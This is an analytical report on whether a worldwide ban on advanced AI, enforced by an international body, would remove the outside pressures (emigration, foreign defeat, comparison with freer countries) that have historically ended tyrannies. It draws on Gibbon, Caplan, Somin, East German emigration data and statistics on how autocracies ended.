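# Emigration, foreign defeat and comparison with freer countries: would a global ban on advanced AI remove the pressures that end tyrannies?

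## The argument that a tyranny with nothing outside it would last

Oppressive governments have often fallen under pressure from beyond their borders. Their subjects fled, foreign armies defeated them, or people at home learned that life was freer in other countries and stopped tolerating their own conditions. For two and a half centuries, writers have inferred that a tyranny over the whole world would face none of these pressures and so might last far longer than any tyranny so far. This argument used to be confined to debates about world government, but it now also appears in debates about artificial intelligence, because some researchers who fear that highly capable AI systems would escape human control want governments to forbid their development everywhere. Enforcing such a ban would require an international authority, an AI-prevention body, and none exists as of December 2026. Critics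 of the ban worry that such a body might be, or become, a global tyranny.

Edward Gibbon wrote the classic statement of this idea in 1776, in the third chapter of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*. One of his two explanations for why Romans under Tiberius or Nero were more wretched than the victims of other despots was that they could not escape. In the Europe of his day, Gibbon argued, a tyrant was restrained by the example of other rulers, censure, the advice of allies and fear of enemies. A man who displeased him could escape across a border and find refuge, a new career, freedom to complain and perhaps a chance of revenge. Romans had no such border within reach. Once one man controlled the empire, Gibbon wrote, "the world became a safe and dreary prison for his enemies".

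Gibbon knew that there were other countries outside the Roman empire, but they were no use to a fugitive who could not reach them or whom they would not keep. Beyond the frontier he would find ocean, desert, hostile tribes whose language he could not speak, and client kings who would gladly hand him back to please the emperor. In a footnote, Gibbon mentions a Roman knight who tried to flee to the Parthians, Rome's rivals in the east, during the reign of Tiberius. The knight got no further than the straits of Sicily, and Tiberius thought the example so harmless that he did not bother to punish him.

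### Some terms

Gibbon's fugitive wants *exit*, which means leaving a state's territory for good. Exit requires permission or ability to leave, and another country that will admit you. The alternative is *voice*, the attempt to change a government from inside by complaint, protest, organisation or vote. Two other pressures don't require anyone to emigrate. *Foreign defeat* is the end of a regime through war, invasion or other force by another state. *Outside comparison* means judging one's own government by what one knows of life under another. Exit, foreign defeat and outside comparison are the three outside pressures.

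A *tyranny* is oppressive rule that its subjects cannot lawfully remove. A *regime* is the group that rules plus its rules for choosing leaders, and it can survive the fall of any one leader. In Rome, the Praetorian guards deserted Nero, three more emperors fell in quick succession after him, and assassins killed Domitian a generation later, but rule by emperors continued. A list of murdered tyrants therefore doesn't prove that tyranny cannot last, because their regimes may have survived them.

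Universal rule need not be cruel. Gibbon thought the Roman Empire, though its subjects could not escape it, had given mankind its happiest period, from the death of Domitian in 96 to the accession of Commodus in 180. The emperors of those years held absolute power and happened to be decent men. But, as Gibbon saw, everyone's happiness depended on one man's character, and Commodus turned out to be cruel. The argument concerns what happens after universal rule becomes cruel, and how long people would then have to wait for it to end.

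### Caplan's dilemma

In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a collection on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were so short-lived, and whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or a lucky accident. He had already posted the core of the argument on the blog Econlib (2005). Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. If these regimes were short-lived by luck, later totalitarians could study their mistakes and avoid them.

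Caplan's answer concerns succession. A totalitarian system depends on leaders who believe in it, so when its founders die, it needs successors who believe in it too. The safest way to produce them would be to raise the next generation of leaders in isolation, with no knowledge of how people live in freer countries. But a state whose leaders know nothing of the outside world falls dangerously behind its rivals. The regime therefore has to let its future leaders see life abroad, and what they see weakens their belief in the system. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. It lasts only as long as there are non-totalitarian states to fall behind. A totalitarian world government could isolate its future leaders without that risk, which is why Caplan named movement towards world government as the great political danger. He thought the great technological danger was anything that made succession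 easier.

Caplan's claim is more specific than Gibbon's. He argues that comparison with other countries influences a few hundred people near the top, because the threat of foreign defeat forces the regime to allow it. His three cases support him unevenly. Only Germany's regime fell to a foreign army. The Communist Party still rules China, though its totalitarian way of ruling faded after Mao. Much of Caplan's evidence is about tyrannies growing milder when a founder dies, and someone could accept all of it and still doubt that outside pressures usually bring regimes down.

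In a later Econlib post, from 2008, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. He admitted that the figure involved guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

### Somin's version and its arithmetic

The legal scholar Ilya Somin gives the fullest modern statement of this argument in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders because he values people's power to "vote with their feet", and he opposes world government for the same reason. A single ballot almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to inform themselves, whereas someone choosing where to live decides which government she lives under and has good reason to research the choice. If a world government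 went wrong, people would have nowhere to move. They would still have a say if it was democratic, but Somin sees no guarantee that it would start or stay democratic.

Somin concedes that a world government might open the borders between its own regions, which would let people escape bad regional policy more freely than they can today. He doubts it would do so, since many governments tolerate or even enforce barriers to internal movement.

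Somin argues that relatively free rival societies have been the greatest threat to totalitarian regimes. Rivals can overthrow such a regime by force, as they did Nazi Germany. Their example can also make its subjects restless and push its rulers into reforms that bring the system down, which is how he explains the collapse of the Soviet bloc in the late 1980s. A global totalitarian regime would face neither risk. Somin also argues that foreign states limit how cruel a tyranny becomes, which is a separate question from how long it lasts. Fear of outside intervention puts some limit on what a dictator does to his own people, and a world government with the only nuclear weapons could threaten a rebellious city without fearing retaliation.

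A tyranny has to arrive before it can endure, and for this Somin offers a calculation. Suppose a democratic world government has a 1% chance each year of falling into dictatorship. Somin puts the risk over a century at 37%. That is a slip: 37% is the chance of escaping. The probability of a hundred safe years in a row is 0.99^100, about 0.37, so the probability of at least one fall into dictatorship is

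1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

The correct figure, 63%, is worse news than the one he printed. On the same assumption the odds pass one half after 69 years.

The 1% is only an illustration, though, and the result depends on it. At 0.1% a year, the risk over a century is under 10%. Somin suspects that the true rate would be above 1%, because most people under an early world government would have little or no experience of democracy. He compares the world's average level of political development to Germany's in 1933 or Russia's in 1917. He also guesses that the chance of full global totalitarianism within a century or two, given a world government, is "far less than 50 percent". That is compatible with a rate above 1%, since most dictatorships are not totalitarian.

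Somin's calculation also leaves out the chance that a dictatorship ends. If a free government has a constant yearly chance *p* of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a constant yearly chance *q* of giving way to a free government, the share of time that people spend under dictatorship settles in the long run at *p*/(*p* + *q*). With Somin's 1% for *p* and an illustrative 5% for *q*, that share is one sixth. If *q* is only 0.1%, the share is about 91%, and if *q* is zero, the first dictatorship never ends. Gibbon, Caplan and Somin are all, in effect, claiming that other states have kept *q* fairly high, and that without them it would drop to almost zero.

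### The argument among people who study advanced AI

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They ask what would follow if AI took over most research and squeezed a century of technical progress into a decade. One of the many consequences they consider is global government. One country or coalition could grow stronger than everyone else combined and become the world's government in practice, or the major powers could agree to stronger global governance to manage the new technologies and stop racing one another. They argue that in either case the government's constitution could last for an extremely long time, because the government would have no competition from other states and would have AI to help preserve it.

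They point out that even a dictator now depends on a coalition of supporters who run the state and put down uprisings, and that those supporters can desert him. An army and police force of obedient machines would end that dependence. Better surveillance and lie detection would expose dissenters early. A regime could also store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty never drifted from one generation to the next. That would solve much of Caplan's succession problem.

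A critic of AI bans can use only part of this argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a world that goes on to build advanced AI, and the devices they worry about most are products of it. A ban that worked would keep those devices from everyone, including whoever ran the ban. An enforcing body that turned tyrannical would still need human soldiers and officials, who could quit. But it might exempt itself and secretly build what it forbade to others, or make do with the considerable surveillance that current AI already allows.

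### The four premises

Put together, these writers supply an argument with four premises.

1. Tyrannical regimes that fell did so largely because of the three outside pressures.
2. An authority at the level of the whole world would remove all three.
3. Nothing inside its territory would take their place.
4. An AI-prevention body would be such an authority, or would become one.

The first three premises imply only that if a world-level authority became a tyranny, the tyranny would last. Whether it would become one is a separate question, and Somin's yearly risk is an attempt to answer it. The fourth premise applies this conclusion to AI.

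The sections on emigration, foreign defeat and seeing that others live more freely use history and social science to test the first premise, one pressure at a time. The argument depends on how large a share "largely" means in that premise. If outside pressures account for half of *q*, removing them lowers *q* from 5% in the earlier example to 2.5%, and dictatorship's long-run share rises from about 17% to about 29%. That would be a serious loss, but far from a permanent one. For tyranny to become permanent, outside pressures would have to account for nearly all of *q*, or removing them would have to weaken the inside pressures too.

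The third premise deserves more attention than it has had. The section on regimes that had no freer neighbour, or no neighbour at all, looks at what happened when outside pressures were weak or missing. Herb Kahler raised another objection in a 2005 comment on Caplan's Econlib post. Another commenter had argued that governments already brush constitutional limits aside and would do so more readily if their subjects had no exit. Kahler answered that would-be despots need an external enemy as an excuse for taking extraordinary powers. Hitler had the reparations that foreign powers had imposed on Germany, and Castro had the United States. A ruler of the whole world would have no foreigners to blame. Kahler added that a true global federation would keep no standing army for a despot to use. A world without other states would therefore lack the pretext they give tyrants as well as the pressure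 they put on them.

The second premise looks true by definition for a *world state*, meaning a single authority with final command of force and law over everyone on earth, because there would be no other state to flee to, fear or envy. Whether it holds for anything less than a world state is an open question closely tied to the fourth premise, so the sections on what an AI-prevention body would control and on which pressures would survive under it discuss the two together. The section on governments acting in concert considers a possibility the four premises leave out, that states could together weaken these pressures without any change in borders.

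### Who applies the argument to a ban on AI

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, made a case of this kind when calls for a pause in AI development were new. He observed that some moratoriums on technology end quickly, as the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research did, while others become indefinite legal bans. He thought an indefinite halt to AI was fairly plausible and probably harmful on balance, partly because enforcing it worldwide might require something close to a world government. He was much less worried about a brief pause.

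Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, has brought the argument to a far larger public, in the language of Christian prophecy. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* describes recordings of four talks he gave in San Francisco in 2025. Thiel's Antichrist wins power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising safety. Thiel counts the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among this figure's "legionnaires", and says they "argue for world government to stop science". He took the lectures to Rome in March 2026 and published a second essay on the theme that July, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, in the religious journal First Things. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Thiel thinks people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom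 are unwittingly building worldwide treaties, harmonised regulation and coordinated AI moratoriums for a future tyrant.

Lichtenberg also remarks that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel. That is a reason to read Thiel warily, though it does not make him wrong. A more serious problem is that he offers little support for the fourth premise. *Voyages to the End of the World*, his first essay on the subject, written with Sam Wolfe for First Things in 2025, consists mostly of readings of fiction, from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* to the manga *One Piece*. It presents fear of technology as a motive for world government and traces that motive to the early nuclear-age slogan "One world or none?" But the campaigners of 1946 had plenty of fear and never got their world government. Thiel's lectures are more useful. Reason reports that his examples of an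 "Antichrist-like system" include tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, and that he complains that an American citizen can no longer escape taxation anywhere on the globe. Governments did this without a world state and with their borders intact.

Caplan had already warned on Econlib in 2008 that overblown doomsday worries could become the rationale for world government. His warning depends partly on the worries being overblown. If the danger is real, the risk of tyranny must be weighed against it, as Somin accepts when he declines to rule out that world government might be the only answer to some grave threat. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the fourth premise less credence than Thiel does. It allows that monitoring and enforcement regimes for dangerous technologies could centralise power, and that totalitarian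 actors could then capture it, but it does not rate this outcome as particularly likely.

How likely it is depends on the body's powers. An international organisation with one task can have members everywhere without commanding an army, writing a criminal code or issuing passports. Somin praises two arrangements of this sort: the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, and the World Trade Organization, which he says places only very modest constraints on sovereignty. He objects to powerful, centralised institutions, which he thinks are the most likely to grow into a world state in all but name. He thinks such a state would be more dangerous without the name, because fewer people would notice it in time. An agreement among a few major powers to inspect one another's data centres would be close to the ozone treaty, while a body with its own troops and the right to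 search any building on earth would be much closer to the institutions he objects to.

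## Emigration: when leaving weakens a regime and when it protects it

Gibbon and Somin both treat people's ability to leave as a check on tyrants, but emigration has also helped some tyrants. In 1980 Fidel Castro's government used a mass boatlift from the port of Mariel to get rid of several thousand current and former political prisoners, along with about 10,000 people who had occupied the Peruvian embassy in Havana in protest. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023) gives this as one of many cases of autocrats picking their opponents for emigration. The first premise depends on exit having helped bring down oppressive regimes. The record is mixed, because the same departure can weaken a regime in one way and protect it in another.

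### What departures cost a regime, and what they save it

Emigration hurts a regime most plainly when skilled people leave. A country that loses its doctors and engineers grows poorer, so rulers try to keep them. When Michel and colleagues wrote, Syria barred engineers from leaving until they had worked for the state for five years.

Departures also reveal discontent. People in a police state hide what they think, so each of them may assume that the neighbours are content, but this is hard to keep believing once the neighbours have left.

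Emigrants can both weaken a regime and help sustain it. They write to relatives about a better life, but the money they send home also supplies the regime with foreign currency. Exiles can organise freely, though many governments harass them abroad. But they are too far away to protest in the capital. By 2023, Cuban exiles in the United States had been organising against the government in Havana for over sixty years, at one point with American weapons, and it was still in power.

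The threat of emigration can also limit how much a ruler takes from people, even if nobody leaves. Of the four effects, this one matters most to the argument about a world without exits.

The *safety valve* works against all of these effects by making a regime more secure when discontented people emigrate. The economist Albert Hirschman described this effect in Europe before the First World War in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). Many actual or potential anarchists, socialists and revolutionaries left for America, and in Italy the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. Many European states also extended the vote during these decades, and Hirschman suggested that they may have dared to do so because so many disaffected people had left. He looked for other scholars discussing this idea and found none, so it remains a conjecture. If he was right, emigration can make a regime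 milder while helping it stay in power.

### The limit that exit puts on rulers

In Gibbon's day, many people hoped that rulers would behave better if their subjects could leave or send their money abroad. Hirschman collected examples of this hope. Montesquieu thought that the bill of exchange, which let merchants send wealth abroad without a trace, had forced princes to govern more wisely than they intended. In 1778, the French statesman Turgot wrote that America's offer of asylum would oblige European governments "to be just and enlightened".

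A simple model shows how far this can go. Let *v* be the value of life in a given country to a particular person, counting her income, her safety, her freedom and anything else she cares about. Moving costs her *m*, which covers fares and bribes but also danger and the loss of family and friends. She leaves if the best *v* on offer elsewhere, minus *m*, is higher than her *v* at home. A ruler who wants to keep her can therefore push her down to

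*v* at home = (best *v* elsewhere) − *m*

and no further. If the best life elsewhere is worth 100 and moving costs 30, he can push her down to 70. If he builds a wall that raises the cost of moving to 90, he can push her down to 10. If life abroad improves to 110, he has to give back 10 points or lose her.

"Elsewhere" means a country that will admit her. If no country will, being free to leave does not limit the regime. Gibbon's fugitives were in roughly this position.

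The limit also differs from person to person. A young doctor who speaks a foreign language may lose 10 by moving, while an elderly farmer may lose 60. A ruler who can treat them differently must leave the doctor with 90 but can leave the farmer with 40. Exit therefore best protects people who can move easily, and they are often already doing well. Hirschman had a similar complaint about capital, whose owners threaten to move it abroad when a government plans to tax privilege or pay for social reform. The threat can stop a decent reform as easily as it can stop theft. The limit also applies only when the ruler wants the person to stay. If he wants a dissident to leave, he may deliberately make her life worse.

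Every state depends on *m* being well above zero. Hirschman cites the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss on the Nambikuara of central Brazil. Families there left a chief who demanded too much or kept too many women for himself, and joined a better-run band, so chiefs had little power to abuse. Hirschman concluded that a state cannot exist where leaving it is almost free. Every state therefore has some room to mistreat people before they leave, and the three outside pressures have never eliminated that room.

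### A burden that every country imposes

Now suppose that every country imposes the same burden *b*, which lowers the value of life by the same amount wherever a person goes. She leaves if

(best *v* elsewhere) − *b* − *m* > (*v* at home) − *b*.

The burden appears on both sides and cancels. Using the first set of numbers, with a moving cost of 30:

| Burden in every country | Best life elsewhere | Lowest a ruler can push life at home | Difference |
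|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 20 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Under the heaviest burden, the value of her life at home falls from 70 to 10, but she has no more reason to leave than she had at the start, so being able to leave does not limit *b*.

Her ability to leave still restrains her own government. In every row, the ruler can take exactly 30 points on top of the common burden before she goes. Leaving is therefore no defence against a burden that applies everywhere, but it still protects her as well as before against everything else, provided that borders stay as easy to cross as they were.

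Uneven enforcement changes the result. Suppose the burden is 60 at home but 45 in one country that enforces the rule less strictly. Life there is worth 55, or 25 after the cost of moving, so the ruler at home must leave her with 25 instead of 10. Exit puts pressure only on the 15 points by which the two countries differ, not on the 45 they share. Anyone running a worldwide rule would have a strong motive to enforce it evenly, since people would otherwise tend to move to the laxest country.

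The algebra does not imply that *b* is oppressive. The Montreal Protocol imposes burdens that nobody can escape by moving, yet few people consider it tyrannical. The American taxes that Thiel complains about are a similar burden, because they still apply to people who move abroad. A global ban on advanced AI would be another. A researcher could still leave a government she hated, but the same ban would apply wherever she went. Only voice, or governments that refused to keep imposing *b*, could restrain it.

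### Why people who can leave may keep quiet

The main claim about exit and voice in Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* was that each can weaken the other. The more people act on their discontent by leaving, the less discontent remains to drive protest.

Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, turned this claim into a small game. A ruler and a population of identical citizens divide something worth 1. If the citizens leave, they end up with *e*, which is the best value elsewhere minus the cost of moving, and the ruler ends up with *r*. The two add up to less than 1, so a departure wastes something that both sides could have shared. Citizens who have not organised can only accept the ruler's offer or go, so he offers them exactly *e*. Citizens who pay a cost *w* to organise can bargain. Gehlbach assumes that the two sides then split the avoided waste equally, which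 gives the citizens (1 + *e* − *r*)/2. Organising is worth its cost when

*w* < (1 − *e* − *r*)/2.

If *e* = 0.3, *r* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.25, quiet citizens get 0.3. Organised citizens get 0.6, or 0.35 net of effort, so citizens organise. If leaving becomes easier and *e* rises to 0.5, quiet citizens get 0.5, while organised ones would get 0.7, or 0.45 net of effort, so citizens keep quiet. Easier exit has silenced them, as Hirschman feared, but they are better off than before, with 0.5 instead of 0.35.

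Gehlbach's game models how well a ruler treats people and doesn't include the regime's collapse. Still, it shows how exit might make a tyranny both gentler and longer-lasting. The four premises are about how long tyranny lasts, so evidence that emigration has softened rulers supports them less than it seems to.

The inequality implies that a world without exits may not be quiet, because people gain most from organising when *e* is zero and they have nothing to fall back on. Gehlbach found that a ruler always benefits from making organisation harder, but that closing the border is a gamble because it lets him take more from his subjects while making them more likely to organise against him. The game assumes that citizens coordinate whenever they would gain from it, which is a strong assumption about people living under a secret police. Nobody in the game leaves, because the ruler always offers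 just enough to keep them, so the number of emigrants is a poor measure of how much pressure the option to leave puts on a government.

### East Germany before and after the Wall

Emigration has shaped this debate at least as much in the case of the German Democratic Republic as in that of any other country. Soviet backing kept this communist state in place in eastern Germany from 1949. Neighbouring West Germany was larger, richer and freer, and it gave East Germans citizenship automatically. At first the East German government let people go, hoping to purge the country of what it called fascist remnants. About 2.7 million people, some 15% of the 1949 population, left in the dozen years after 1949, and they were disproportionately young and well educated. Departures peaked in 1953, the year the authorities crushed an uprising. West German figures in *East-West German Immigration Statistics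 (1962–1990)*, from the online collection German History in Documents and Images, put arrivals in the West that year at 331,390. People were also moving east, and East German figures in the same table add up to nearly 580,000 arrivals from the West between 1951 and 1961.

East Germany made emigration illegal in 1952 and began sealing its land border, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin. It closed that route in August 1961 by building the Wall. Arrivals in the West fell from 207,026 in 1961 to 21,365 in 1962.

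Hirschman compared this with Ireland, where emigration to Britain in the late 1950s reached about 15 people per thousand a year and voters began to fear that the country was dying. Irish politicians responded in 1958 with an economic development plan, which was an attempt to raise *v*, whereas East Germany raised *m*. Hirschman was unsure how much the plan slowed emigration, because Britain's economy was weakening at the same time.

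The Wall never stopped legal emigration. East Germany approved an average of about 25,000 departures a year from 1962 to 1988, according to Michel and colleagues. Pensioners could leave most easily. In 1976 the interior minister told colleagues in private that people with a hostile attitude who kept asking to leave should be allowed to go, and a 1977 directive set out how officials should judge such cases. From 1983 Erich Mielke, head of the Stasi secret police, personally approved every successful application. He saw no sense in keeping political prisoners who wanted to leave, because the state had to feed them.

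Michel and colleagues tested whether officials favoured opponents. They drew a random sample from 27,856 files in the East Berlin archive, covering applications open at some point in the 1980s, and coded 540 of them, more than 20,000 pages. The government approved 29% of first applications. Active opposition, such as protesting or contacting Western journalists, raised the chance of approval by 11.9 percentage points, after allowing for age, occupation and other differences. The effect was nearly three times as large among people applying for the fourth time or more. Professionals were less than half as likely to be approved as the unemployed. People over 60 had about a 60% chance of approval, compared with roughly 25% for everyone else.

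Opposition also made applicants 15.5 percentage points more likely to face surveillance or prison for applying. If the regime had let its opponents leave for the West without punishing them first, people who only wanted a better flat would have started defying the government too. Punishment meant that only the most determined applicants persisted, and those were the people the regime most wanted to lose.

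The files show what officials in one city were trying to do, but not whether it made the regime safer. The events of 1984 suggest that any benefit was brief. West Germany had lent East Germany's nearly bankrupt government two billion marks on conditions that included easier emigration, and the Soviet Union was also pressing for concessions because it wanted a disarmament agreement. New rules in late 1983 allowed people with relatives abroad to apply to leave. First-time applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Counts of the resulting departures vary. GHDI gives 40,974 arrivals in West Germany that year, while another count puts total emigration at about 74,000.

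Dissident groups lost so many members that some could barely function for a while, as the Stasi had intended. East German crime records, which include attempts to flee, allow a comparison between counties that lost an above-median share of their people in 1984 and counties that lost a smaller share. In 1985, illegal border crossings in the high-emigration counties fell relative to the others by about 15% of their earlier average, and other political crimes fell by about 13%. By 1987 the pattern had reversed. Over the whole period after the wave, border crimes in the high-emigration counties rose by more than 200% relative to the others. Petitions about exit permits, another sign of how many people wanted to leave, rose by about half.

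The government chose whom to release, so these counties were not a random group. However, border crime in the two sets of counties had moved in parallel before 1984. The change probably happened because each emigrant gave relatives at home a ground for applying, and because neighbours learned that open defiance got results. According to an internal government report, every approved departure produced an estimated one or two new applicants.

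### The autumn of 1989

In 1989 Hungary, still communist but reforming, opened its border with the West, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Others stayed and protested. In Leipzig they demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September, with more than 300,000 people taking part on 6 November. Some chanted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". On 9 November party leaders tried to buy time by promising easier emigration while still requiring people to apply for passports. Crowds took the announcement to mean that the border was open and went to the Wall. One checkpoint commander was told by his superiors to let the most aggressive people through with a stamp that would bar them from returning, so even that night officials were trying to get rid of opponents by letting them leave. By December the government was negotiating with the opposition.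 Free elections followed in March 1990, and East Germany joined West Germany that October.

Hirschman had to revise his theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). He accepted that mass flight and mass protest had together brought down the East German regime, after decades in which they had mostly been alternatives. He attributed this partly to the flight showing that the state could no longer stop its citizens from leaving and was losing its authority, which encouraged people who had been afraid to protest. Those who felt attached to the country also found it harder to stay silent as others abandoned it.

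Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the exodus gave protesters a focal point, an event so conspicuous that they could rally around it without an organisation to tell them when. He thinks that a popular movement under a tightly controlled regime needs some such outside trigger to start. Mueller (1999), in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, goes further and treats leaving together as a form of collective action, often the only one available to ordinary people under such governments.

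Emigration helps an opposition only up to a point. Gehlbach reports that Pfaff and Kim compared departures and protests across East German localities and found an inverted U. More departures went with more protest in places that few people had left, but with less protest in places that many had left. Losing a few members can give an opposition group a cause, but the group cannot survive losing most of its organisers. People in some dissident circles complained that members came and went so fast that they hardly knew one another.

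Emigration may explain only part of East Germany's collapse, because the Soviet Union, which had crushed dissent in the past, was now making it plain that it would not intervene. In Gehlbach's terms, the cost of organising, *w*, fell while the value of leaving, *e*, rose, and a large enough fall in *w* would explain the protests by itself. Poland and Hungary were already dismantling one-party rule that year without an exodus on this scale. The loss of Soviet protection therefore looks like the more general cause, while the opening through Hungary better explains why East Germany collapsed so suddenly.

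East Germany is the best-known case of exit helping to destroy a tyranny, but its conditions were also very rare among tyrannies. Its citizens could move to West Germany, where they spoke the language, often had family and became full citizens on arrival, and whose television they already watched. Most people who want to flee a dictatorship face a much higher *m* and may find no country willing to take them. Open borders also put the East German state itself at risk, as well as its rulers, because without socialism it had little reason to remain a separate country, whereas Poland would still be Poland without communism.

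### The liberals who left after 1848

Emigration may also do damage long after the emigrants leave. The 1848 revolutions in the German states produced an elected parliament, but the old rulers had regained control by 1851. About 600,000 Germans, many of them liberals, left for the United States between 1849 and 1854. In *Exit and Voice*, a study still in progress, Barsbai and Rapoport (2026) ask whether the places these emigrants left were later more receptive to the Nazis.

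The researchers used American passenger lists to estimate emigration from 242 Prussian counties between 1849 and 1854, and compared it with the Nazi vote in 1928, allowing for economic conditions, local newspapers and the politics of each area's representatives in 1848. Where emigration was one standard deviation higher, about half a percent of the population, the Nazi share of the vote was 0.41 percentage points higher. That is a quarter of the average Nazi share in these counties, which was only 1.6%. Emigration just before and just after this period showed no such link, as one would expect if it mattered who left. A separate comparison of 3,303 towns found a smaller association, about 11% of the average Nazi vote. A talk abstract, *Selective emigration after Germany's failed 1848 revolutions*, attributes 10 to 20% of the Nazis' 1928 votes to the exodus.

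One reason for caution is that only about 15% of the passenger records give a last place of residence. To test whether the link was causal, Barsbai and Rapoport also used variation in emigration that came from unusual rainfall in the mid-1840s combined with older family links to America. The resulting estimate was similar but statistically weak. The Nazis were also a fringe party in 1928, and the link looks much smaller after they gained mass support. By the study's town figures, a comparable difference in emigration went with a difference of about 1.4 points in the Nazi vote share in 1933, when the average share was 42.6%. Nor was the association stronger in places that had sent liberals to the 1848 parliament, where one would expect the loss of liberals to matter most. The study can explain little of Hitler's rise, but it is suggestive evidence that emigration that acts as a safety valve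 can deprive a country of people who would later have defended its freedom.

### Autocracies that choose who may leave

East Germany's selective permits were typical. Michel and colleagues found that about 82% of autocracies let some people leave but not everyone. *Controlling Voice and Loyalty* (Larratt‐Smith and Leon, 2025) traces similar choices in Latin America back to the colonial period, when governments tried to reduce dissent at home without creating hostile exile communities abroad. In 2023 Michel and colleagues wrote that the governments of Venezuela, Russia, Zimbabwe and Hungary had grown more secure because their opponents left in disproportionate numbers.

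In research across many countries, emigration from autocracies tends to precede the spread of democratic norms, more political competition and changes of regime. Freer exit also goes with less protest and less civil conflict. Both findings could be right if losing protesters has an immediate effect and the influence of emigrants builds up over years. But a government that is losing control may also be unable to stop people from leaving, in which case emigration would predict its fall without having caused it.

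On this evidence, emigration has probably raised the yearly chance that a dictatorship ends, though by much less than Gibbon's picture of the trapped Roman suggests, and under some governments it has lowered that chance. A world state would not face the threat of people leaving, but it also could not get rid of opponents by letting them go. Castro could send the embassy protesters abroad, whereas a world government would have to imprison, kill, buy off or tolerate such people. Michel and colleagues point out that buying off opponents leaves less for a ruler's own supporters, and that heavy repression builds up security forces that may one day betray him.

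## Foreign defeat, and how often it is what ends a regime

Caplan and Somin both use Nazi Germany as their example of a tyranny that foreigners destroyed, and it is as clear a case as any. Allied armies conquered the whole country in 1945, ending the regime. Most other cases are less clear, because foreign power can bring rulers down in several ways, only some of which amount to foreign defeat.

Sometimes foreigners remove a leader but leave his regime in place. British and Soviet forces invaded Iran in 1941 and Reza Shah Pahlavi gave up his throne, but his son succeeded him and the monarchy lasted until the revolution of 1979.

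A lost war can also turn people at home against their rulers. In 1982 Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands and lost them again to Britain. General Galtieri, who led the government, resigned within days of the defeat. Military rule continued for more than a year, until an elected government replaced it in 1983. This can fairly be called a case of foreign defeat, although Argentines removed the regime themselves and no British army came near Buenos Aires.

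Finally, a state may exhaust itself keeping up with its military rivals, as the Soviet Union is usually said to have done. Nobody invaded it, so its end was not foreign defeat in the strict sense, though rivalry is still a pressure from outside. It is unclear how much the rivalry mattered. Majalla's *Paths to Power* attributes the collapse to economic decay, the leaders' misjudgement of what reform would do, and the loss of international support. Military competition may lie behind the first two, because a huge army strains an economy and fear of falling behind gives leaders a reason to gamble on reform, much as in Caplan's dilemma. But the Cold War had lasted over forty years when the Soviet Union fell, so rivalry alone cannot explain the timing. A badly run economy can also decay without any rivals.

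### How autocracies have ended since 1946

Estimating what share of tyrannies fell to outside pressure requires a list of all of them, not just the famous cases. The most useful list is in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), which covers 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some point between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Autocracy is a broader category than tyranny in this report's sense, because some autocracies were fairly mild.

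Geddes and her co-authors use the word *regime* in much the same sense as the first section. In their data, a regime ends if an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, if it is removed by force and replaced by a government that follows different rules, or if the ruling group itself markedly changes the rules. Only about 45% of leadership changes in the autocracies they cover also ended the regime.

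At the end of 2010, 57 of the 280 regimes were still in power, according to *all_gwf_periods*, a guide to the data. The other 223 had ended. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) gives the share that ended in each way. The numbers marked "about" in the table below are worked out from those shares.

| How the regime ended | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | 35% | 77 |
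| Election | 26% | 59 |
| Popular uprising | 17% | 38 |
| Insurgency or civil war | 8% | 17 |
| Insiders changed the rules | 8% | about 18 |
| Foreign imposition or invasion | 4% | about 9 |
| The state dissolved or lost control of its territory | 2% | about 5 |

Foreign states ended about one autocratic regime in 25. Coups were the most common ending because soldiers usually obey orders, so a handful of officers can carry one out. An uprising needs crowds, and an election needs roughly half the adult population. No incumbent ran in over half of the elections that ended a regime, and military rulers who had agreed to step down organised most of those.

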